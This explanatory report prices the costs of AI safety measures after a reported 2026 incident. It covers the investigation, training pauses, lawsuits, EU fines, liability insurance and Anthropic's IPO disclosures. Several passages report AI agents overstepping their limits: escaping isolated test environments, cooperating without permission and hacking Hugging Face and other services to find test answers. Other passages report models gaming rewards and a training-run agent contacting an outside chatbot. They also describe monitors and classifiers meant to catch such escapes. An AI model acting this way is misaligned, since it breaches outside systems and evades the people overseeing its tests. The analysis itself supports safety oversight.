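In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on the models got out, cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five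 customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also got into four other outside services.

### The bill, item by item

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't given a dollar figure.

| Item | What is known | Cost in dollars |
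|---|---|---|
| Compute for the investigation | Published: 3 million chip-hours by 5 August | Estimated: $4 million to $15 million |
| Pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Published: two weeks | Unknown |
| Delay to the largest planned training run | Published: held until 28 August | Unknown |
| Staff moved to security, safety and alignment | Published: that it happened, but not how many moved | Unknown |
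| Outside investigators | Published: their names | Unknown |
| Lawsuits and official inquiries | Published: two lawsuits and several demands for answers | Unknown |
| Compensation for Hugging Face | Published: a request for $100 million of compute | Unknown |
| Help for outside defenders | Published: a $1 billion commitment | Unknown, and possibly unrelated |

The investigation is the only cost with an independent estimate. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reports a range from three infrastructure experts and considers about $7 million a safe bet. The range works out to $1.33 to $5 per chip-hour, depending on the type of chip. OpenAI may have taken the chips from its research budget, in which case the investigation displaced research rather than requiring extra cash. The investigation continued after 5 August, so the final total is probably higher.

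OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its findings, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour. None of their fees are public.

The legal costs are still growing. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California sued in November, alleging at least 80 incidents and seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents would total only $400,000. Twenty lawyers working 1,000 hours each at $1,000 an hour would cost $20 million, and a court order restricting OpenAI's tests could cost far more than either. Members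 of a Senate subcommittee have also demanded answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*, and so has a coalition of state attorneys general.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute to help his company's users build cyber defences. He also asked for a full record of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million is a poor measure of Hugging Face's own losses, which nobody has published.

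The largest published sum, and the hardest to interpret, comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, along with training and support, for water utilities, local governments, small banks and similar organisations. OpenAI hopes they will use it all within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI still keeps about 70% of its revenue after server costs, supplying that access would cost it roughly $300 million, or $150 million if defenders used only half. The cost would be higher if the same chips could have served paying customers, and lower if the defenders later became paying customers. OpenAI doesn't link the programme to the breach, so counting the $1 billion as a cost of the breach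 would almost certainly be wrong.

The breach isn't the only cause of the other costs either. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the breach and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). An estimate of what the breach cost should therefore include only costs that OpenAI would otherwise have avoided. For example, if the evidence about Astra would have led to a one-week pause on its own, the breach accounts for only the second week of the two-week pause.

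### Pricing idle and redirected compute

The pauses could easily be the most expensive item. An outsider can estimate their cost with a simple formula:

Cost of a pause = chips × hours × price per chip-hour × (1 − r) + cost of delay

Here r is the value of the chips' work during the pause divided by the value of their usual work. Suppose a developer pauses its usual work on 50,000 chips for two weeks, at $2 per chip-hour. That is 16.8 million chip-hours, worth $33.6 million.

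| What the chips do during the pause | r | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $33.6 million |
| Smaller experiments, worth half as much | 0.5 | $16.8 million |
| Other work of equal value | 1 | None |

At the experts' prices for OpenAI's chips, the top row would range from about $22 million to $84 million. OpenAI probably belongs in the middle rows, because it continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on its products. It may also have used some of the paused chips for the investigation. In that case, adding the cost of the investigation to the full $33.6 million would count the same chips twice.

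A developer usually can't save money by returning chips it isn't using. The New Republic reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and can't cancel most of these agreements. One set of agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a tenth of that capacity stood idle for two weeks, Anthropic would waste about $143 million.

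Delay added a further cost, which for OpenAI's largest run was probably greater than the cost of idle chips. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It hasn't said when that run would otherwise have gone ahead. If the hold delayed the resulting model by four weeks but not the model's replacement, and the model would have earned an extra $20 million a week, OpenAI lost $80 million even if every chip had other useful work. It lost less if its competitors slowed down too, and Anthropic did pause some of its training that summer.

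### How one breach changes the estimate

A breach can also change how much leadership should spend in future, because it is evidence about how likely another one is. Suppose executives think there is an 80% chance that their safeguards are good, with a 2% yearly risk of a breach, and a 20% chance that they are poor, with a 50% yearly risk. The overall yearly risk of a breach is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. If a breach happens, the chance that the safeguards are poor rises from 20% to 86%, because a breach is much more likely with poor safeguards. If nothing else changes, the risk of a breach in the following year rises to 43%.

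Suppose each breach costs the company $200 million, and a new safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve the probability of a breach. Before the Hugging Face breach, the company could expect the safeguard to save $11.6 million a year, so rejecting it was reasonable. Afterwards, the estimated probability of another breach is higher, and the expected savings rise to $43.4 million a year, more than the safeguard costs. An executive who approves it only after the breach may be responding sensibly to evidence rather than panicking.

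OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote that the breach showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

Some of the protection OpenAI lacked also looks cheap. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the evaluations used $20 million of inference compute, monitoring them at a 20% overhead would have cost $4 million, no more than the lowest estimate for the investigation.

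This comparison overstates the case for monitoring. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and before July it would have had to pay for monitoring on many evaluations where nothing went wrong. An alert also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. An OpenAI team had seen agents getting disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Clearer rules about whom to tell would have cost almost nothing.

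### What other developers changed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar incidents and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then reported further unauthorised actions in its own tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, and asked outside testers to check their environments before every evaluation.

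In mid-August, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. But less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training. Meta also reported similar escapes from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

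Anthropic's best-known staff move, the reassignment of 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, came earlier. By the company's own account, it was part of an effort that began in early April, when its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presented the reassignment as one of the changes Anthropic made after the incidents.

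If the 150 engineers were away for three months, at a full cost of $1 million each per year, the total came to $37.5 million. Anthropic would have spent that money anyway, so the actual loss was what the engineers would have built in that time, plus the delay to the features their colleagues paused.

### Do incidents free money that forecasts don't?

The timing of OpenAI's response supports what safety staff sometimes suspect, that leadership will pay for protection only after something goes wrong. When signs of trouble appeared in early July, OpenAI's staff repaired the affected system and the evaluations resumed. After OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face breach, it immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or reach the internet. It later moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and held back its largest run. Forlini describes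 the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. A source told Axios that the breach had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely.

The comparison with early July is imperfect because the leaders handling the earlier problem didn't have all the information. They might have stopped the evaluations if they had known more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, which suggests that a lack of information was at least part of the problem.

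Anthropic's April effort is good evidence against the claim. Its security team persuaded the company to interrupt research and product work three months before the July disclosures. In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those environments for problems. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing the model game its rewards. No outside victim forced Anthropic to do any of this, although it was responding to faults it had already seen as well as to forecasts.

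OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's development is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company did so because internal evaluations couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its existing policy required this, and Astra had no part in the breach. But OpenAI made the decision on 7 August, less than three weeks after learning what its agents had done, so leadership may have read the evaluation results more cautiously than it would have in June.

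Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, after the breach had become public. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before its stock-market listing, at a time when Altman wanted employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company disputes that it disbanded the team.

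If the report is right, a serious incident didn't protect the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI may not have cut its total spending on preparedness, since specialists in other teams could do the same work, and it may have planned the reorganisation before July. Still, repairs seem to have fared much better than forecasting. Incidents may free money mainly for repairs, while forecasts can free money if a senior team has the authority to act on them or an existing policy specifies the required response.

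### Security spending and alignment spending

OpenAI's response combines security, alignment and evaluation work. Security work limits what a model can reach, through stronger isolation and tighter control of internet access. Alignment work is meant to keep the model from attempting a breach, for instance by rewarding it for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Evaluations test whether either has worked. OpenAI describes the three separately but hasn't published how much money, compute or staff each received, so outsiders can't tell how much of the response went to alignment research.

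The order in which a company buys safety measures affects how valuable each one looks. Suppose there is a 40% chance each year that a model under test seriously tries to break out, and a 20% chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose also that a breach would cost $500 million.

| Work funded | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 20% | $40 million |
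| Security | 40% | 5% | $10 million |
| Alignment | 4% | 20% | $4 million |
| Both | 4% | 5% | $1 million |

If the alignment work costs $15 million, it pays for itself when leadership considers it first, because it saves $36 million, but not when leadership funds security first, because it then saves only $9 million. After a breach, security usually comes first because engineers know which vulnerabilities to fix. But the table covers only models under test. A customer's agent often needs internet access to do its job, so isolation offers much less protection, and the alignment work may be worth far more than $9 million.

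OpenAI's own tests suggest that alignment can make a large difference. In simulated tests with tempting targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, tried to reach those targets 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company already had that software, so using it in evaluations may be better value than much of the new spending. However, it could make some tests of a model's full abilities less informative.

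These tests imitate the July breach, so a good score mostly shows that a model is less likely to repeat it. GPT-6.1 Astra later failed internal tests of whether it stayed within its permitted scope, even though its predecessor had good results.

### Paying to prevent the last incident

A developer that bases its safety budget on past incidents tends to fund protection against whatever has already happened, because a team that wants to fix a known vulnerability can show what happened when, who was harmed and how much it cost. A team worried about something that has never happened can offer only a forecast, even if the expected loss is larger.

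Suppose that after repairs, a developer faces a 2% chance each year of another breach like July's, which would cost it $200 million, and a 1% chance that thieves steal a model and use it to cause $5 billion of damage. The expected yearly losses are $4 million from the breach and $50 million from the theft. If $10 million could halve either risk, it would reduce expected losses by $2 million if spent on preventing the breach and $25 million if spent on preventing the theft. Leadership could easily choose to spend it on preventing another breach because everyone remembers the one in July.

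The loss from one breach can also be a poor guide to the loss from the next. The July agents accessed a handful of datasets, but Forlini notes that a similar breach could reach a hospital or a financial institution. A developer that estimated the loss from every future breach from OpenAI's bill would leave out most of the harm that makes breaches worth preventing.

Forecasts also miss some problems that incidents later reveal. Anthropic's forecasting effort in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and the three incidents the company reported in July happened in a third-party environment.

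Preventing a repeat can also take more than one round of spending. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If this unproven account is right, OpenAI still had good reason to spend money on preventing the kind of failure it had just experienced.

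OpenAI acknowledges that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and says it prioritizes general techniques. A company could support that priority with a spending rule. For example, if a breach led it to release $100 million for safety, leadership could reserve $40 million for threats that haven't yet caused an incident. Someone would then have to rank those threats without past harm or costs as evidence. At OpenAI, the preparedness team was responsible for that kind of work.

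## How much of a loss the developer would pay: liability, fines and insurance

In the ransomware example, the developer bore only 5% of the damage its model added, so a safeguard that was worth its price to society lost the company money. Courts, regulators and insurers can raise that percentage by shifting some of third parties' losses onto the company.

### What a court might award

If victims sue, the developer should expect to pay

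Expected payment = probability of harm × probability that a claim succeeds × sum awarded

The $2 billion incident used earlier has a yearly probability of 3%. If victims have a 50% chance of winning and courts award them half of what they lost, the developer's expected payment is 3% × 50% × $1 billion = $15 million a year. This is equivalent to the earlier assumption that the developer bears $500 million of the loss. Under that assumption, the $25 million safeguard, which cuts the probability to 1%, left the company $10 million a year worse off. If a new law raised the chance of a successful claim to 90% and courts awarded the full $2 billion, the safeguard would reduce expected payments by $36 million a year. Together with its $5 million of extra profit, this would leave the company $16 million a year better off, although the safeguard would prevent exactly as much harm as before.

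The chance that a claim succeeds depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, victims have to show that the developer took too little care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. They conclude that voluntary AI standards may already influence American courts. Cristian Trout is less optimistic in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), writing that courts in practice mostly compare a company's behaviour with its industry's best practices, which could set a low standard in a young industry.

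On either view, safety work can reduce what a developer expects to pay under negligence by making both an accident and a successful lawsuit less likely. If the safeguard also gives the company good evidence of care, and this cuts the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 20%, the expected payment falls from $15 million to $2 million (1% × 20% × $1 billion). But a company can also make lawsuits less likely to succeed without making accidents less likely. Trout cites research which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damning information. That tactic is much less useful under strict liability, because the developer pays whether or not it was careless.

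Courts also struggle with harms that are diffuse, appear decades later or have no clear cause. A company hit by ransomware might never learn which AI model the gang used. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse. If courts agreed, the developer's share in the ransomware example could rise from 5% to above the 12% at which the safeguard paid for itself.

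Claims against AI companies are already large. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary invented a lawsuit against it. The company claims in its complaint that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These insurers sell cover, so their estimate may be high. But the article also cites Moody's Analytics' view that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what users post, may protect AI companies less because they help to produce the content.

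### Losses larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, and lawyers call it judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate its victims in full. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects a company's behaviour. Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one gives it no more financial reason to take precautions.

Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion, faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, and would be liable for all of the damage.

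| Loss from the disaster | Expected loss to everyone, per year | Expected payment by the developer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million |

Halving the probability of a $1 trillion loss, five times the company's value, is worth $500 million a year to everyone combined and $100 million a year to the developer. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the value to everyone rises to $5 billion a year, but the value to the developer is still $100 million.

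The effect is even worse for work that limits damage instead of preventing it. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the loss from $1 trillion to $300 billion would be worth $700 million a year to society as a whole, but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way.

A small effect works in the other direction. Safety spending is slightly cheaper for a company that would lose everything in a disaster, because if the disaster happened, victims would have taken that money anyway. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, though, the discount is only 0.1%.

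Trout tests whether developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from early 2025, he found that Alphabet and Microsoft easily could, while many startups might go bankrupt. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a possible exception because it might have been able to raise more money. By June 2026 Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, well above the $20 billion in Trout's test, according to figures quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

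In November investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion at its listing price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But victims of a catastrophe couldn't collect that much, because most of that value comes from expected future profits. If the catastrophe destroyed 90% of the company's value, only about $150 billion would be left.

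Trout concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash to cover an accident. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence. This is convincing for a $20 billion accident at a company as rich as Anthropic, but less so for losses in the trillions, where even a calm and patient executive would have only a small fraction of the right incentive to prevent them.

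A government can lower the developer's payment further by promising to help. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop for AI liabilities. The United States already caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiation accidents at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues say the cap ensures quick compensation but doesn't reduce the risk of harm. If a similar law capped liability at $20 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall to $20 million a year in every row of the table.

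### Fines

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a rule even if nobody has been hurt, so a fine doesn't require proof of what caused a disaster. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, so a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.05 billion. That's about 0.07% of its value at listing, or 6 cents on an $83 share, which is too little to threaten the company.

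However, the law refers to turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic has grown so fast that the year matters more than the percentage. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, which gives a maximum fine of $138 million. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). If the last quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. A fine imposed in 2027 could be about eleven times as large as one imposed in 2026 for the same conduct.

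Market value is the right comparison for judging whether a company could survive a fine, but the cost of obeying the rule is a better one for judging whether the fine would change a decision. Suppose a required safeguard would delay a model by ten weeks, at $20 million a week, and leadership sees a 20% chance of the maximum fine if it skips the safeguard. On $35 billion of revenue, the expected fine is $210 million, slightly more than the $200 million cost of the delay. On 2025 revenue, the expected fine would be about $28 million, and a leadership that cared only about money would skip the safeguard.

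American state penalties are far smaller. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes of its third quarter. The law also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which may matter more than the penalty because a victim's lawyer can compare what a company promised with what it did.

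Another weakness of fines as a substitute for liability is that the maximum grows with the company's revenue rather than the harm. A developer that causes $50 billion of damage faces the same EU maximum as one with equal revenue that breaks a rule without hurting anyone. Regulators can still fine the more harmful developer more, up to that maximum.

### The cover that insurers sell

Insurance could in principle put a yearly price on all of these risks, but the largest developers can't buy nearly enough of it. They hold ordinary policies such as general liability and cyber insurance, but Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus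 that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, they total about $100 million a year and rarely exceed $130 million. If all the businesses rely on one model and a single fault triggers every claim, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.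 It has to have that $10 billion available. If investors want 8% a year for putting it at risk, premiums must bring in $900 million a year, with $100 million for expected claims and $800 million for the investors.

Many insurers have prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Standard wording for these exclusions became available in January 2026. The broadest version removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports. Few insurers have put them into effect so far. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, aicentral reports, and the broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to leave insurers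 that impose them. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* still predicts that exclusions will spread to the policies that protect directors and professional firms.

These exclusions mostly affect the developers' customers, but they could also cost the developers money. A hospital that loses its cover for AI errors may ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if a claim arises. OpenAI and Microsoft have already made such promises for copyright claims. An indemnity moves a loss onto the developer by contract, without a new law or court case, and gives the sales team a reason to care how often the model makes expensive mistakes.

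AI-specific policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works, so policies with the black-box exclusion may give a frontier developer almost no protection against its most important risks.

### Premiums as a price for risk

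The case for insurance is that a premium gives safety teams a monetary estimate of risk, which they lack. An insurer has to estimate the chance of harm because its own money is at stake, and the developer has to pay a premium based on that estimate every year, even if no disaster happens.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover of a few hundred million dollars for catastrophic AI risk would cost roughly 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. An insurer aiming for 50% would expect $12 million in claims a year, equivalent to a 4% annual chance of paying the full $300 million.

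A safety team could use a premium without knowing any of this. If an insurer quotes 8% without a certain safeguard and 6% with it, the safeguard saves $6 million a year, which the team can list in its proposal as a cost reduction. Something like this is starting to happen. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to a de facto audit. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters also ask for evaluation results and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits).

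The same article warns that an insurer can treat these answers as guarantees and refuse to pay if they are wrong. This makes careful evaluation more valuable, because a company could lose its whole policy over a sloppy test. But the same risk may also discourage candour. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that a safety problem reported inside a company could in some circumstances let an insurer deny the cover that protects executives from personal liability. Some executives would respond by fixing problems faster, but others might prefer to leave them unrecorded.

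The main objection to the case for premiums is that insurers lack the data to set them. Insurers normally base prices on past claims, and there have been no catastrophic AI claims. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI company, and Trout concedes that the difficulty is real. Insurers would have to model how accidents happen, much as SaferAI did for cyberattacks, and until they do, they would rely on crude measures such as a company's size and the industries it serves.

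A premium based on size and industry does little to help a safety team justify its spending, because adding a safeguard doesn't lower the premium. Trout answers that crude premiums would still discourage companies from deploying risky products too widely, and that insurers can require certain precautions as a condition of cover. Cyber insurers already do this with two-step logins. The second argument is stronger, because an insurer can judge that a precaution is worth requiring without knowing whether the yearly risk is 1% or 4%.

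Insurers have a mixed record of pricing other disasters. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths under life insurance fairly well. They did not anticipate terrorism before 2001 or business closures during Covid-19, though he notes that governments and markets didn't either. AI probably poses both kinds of risk. Insurers know that a model might help someone attack a power grid, but they can't price a type of accident that nobody has thought of.

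High premiums can also mislead executives about how likely harm is. In the example of the 10,000 businesses, the premiums were nine times the expected claims because the insurer had to keep so much money in reserve. An executive who read those premiums as a forecast would think harm was several times more likely than the insurer did.

### When compulsory insurance would reduce harm

Insurance can make harm more likely, since a company that has passed on its losses has less reason to prevent them. Trout's paper examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance and could gain from the policy he recommends, though it didn't fund the paper.

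He argues that how much insurers can reduce harm depends first on how badly companies behave without insurance. For small, frequent product faults, customers already punish careless developers, so insurers can add little. He sees the most room for improvement in rare disasters that harm outsiders. He also argues that insurers put more effort into a few large clients than into many small ones, and more into policies above about $100 million. Specialised insurers prevent losses better than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, do it best. Clear and strict liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

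Trout therefore proposes a law that covers only the few companies at the frontier and only specific catastrophic risks. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. Policies couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological or nuclear harms. Developers couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the premiums would only move money within the company.

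Private insurers would probably refuse to sell cover much above $500 million. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and have the government threaten to make insurers cover developers jointly if they didn't form one. The model is the American nuclear operators' mutual, which insures only members of the joint institute the operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, and uses the institute's inspections when it sets premiums. A fair objection is that the operators already had liability insurance from another insurer when the accident happened.

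At a premium of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, or up to 0.6% of Anthropic's trailing revenue. That is affordable, but the cover is small compared with the disasters in question. Like a judgment-proof company, an insurer that pays at most $2 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $3 billion or $3 trillion. Trout answers that a company's precautions probably don't change much once the potential damage is large enough. That seems right for measures that prevent accidents, but not for ones that limit the damage.

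Even with compulsory insurance, Trout expects companies to fund too little exploratory research. A single insurer for the whole industry would solve part of the spillover problem, because it would benefit when one developer's discovery prevented accidents at another. But it would still save only its own payouts, not the full cost of each accident. In the earlier example, a $40 million project might make $10 billion accidents less likely at five developers. Society should fund the project if it has a 13% chance of working, but an insurer that paid $2 billion per accident would need a 64% chance.

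Trout thinks an insurer would support research that makes its clients' existing products safer, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to control AI agents that might be untrustworthy. It would have no reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that none of its clients use, so he still considers public grants essential. Under negligence rules, a single insurer might oppose research that raised the industry's standard of care, because clients that failed to keep up would be easier to sue.

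## What investors were told and how they reacted: Anthropic's listing and training delay

Investors can affect safety spending before anything goes wrong, because they supply money and can sell their shares if they dislike a decision. Google and Meta have been public companies for years, but their advertising businesses make it hard to see what investors think of their AI safety work. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Reuters described it as the first publicly traded company focused entirely on AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model to make it safer.

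### Safety spending in the prospectus

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes its business, finances and risks to potential investors. Wang and Soni, who reported on a September draft for Reuters, found that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and described the returns on them as unclear. The company said it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive AI talent and safety, but it didn't disclose how much safety received. It still expected that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI.

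Anthropic was much more definite about new models. It said in the same draft that they drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue. It also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". An investor could link a late model to lost sales, but had no figures linking safety spending to any outcome.

Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute during a week in July. If the share was the same throughout the first half, safety used less than $540 million worth of compute, because research accounts for only part of the $9 billion. This rough ceiling excludes salaries and the safeguards that run on customers'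 traffic.

Companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, since investors can't easily sue over a danger they were warned about. A warning that safety may not pay is therefore weak evidence of what leadership believes, and so is the section's length (about 94 pages in Anthropic's public version and about 38 in SpaceX's). The claim that the market will reward safety is also weak evidence, because nobody can yet prove the forecast false.

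Specific facts are more informative because a company can be sued for getting them wrong. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the October filing that it had delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to guard against theft. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

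The newsletter thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay Anthropic disclosed counts against the second conclusion, but only modestly, because it was just over a month.

Anthropic also argues that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Investors who accept this could count almost any spending on a bigger model as a contribution to safety, which would make an undisclosed safety budget even harder to judge.

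### Who can approve an expensive delay

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its board to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of those its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. Anthropic tells investors that pursuing this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if doing so reduces near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

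The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. In the earlier example, a $25 million safeguard left the company $10 million worse off but was worth $20 million when everyone's losses were counted. Anthropic's board could approve or reject that safeguard.

Control of the company is split between several groups:

| Group | What it controls | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
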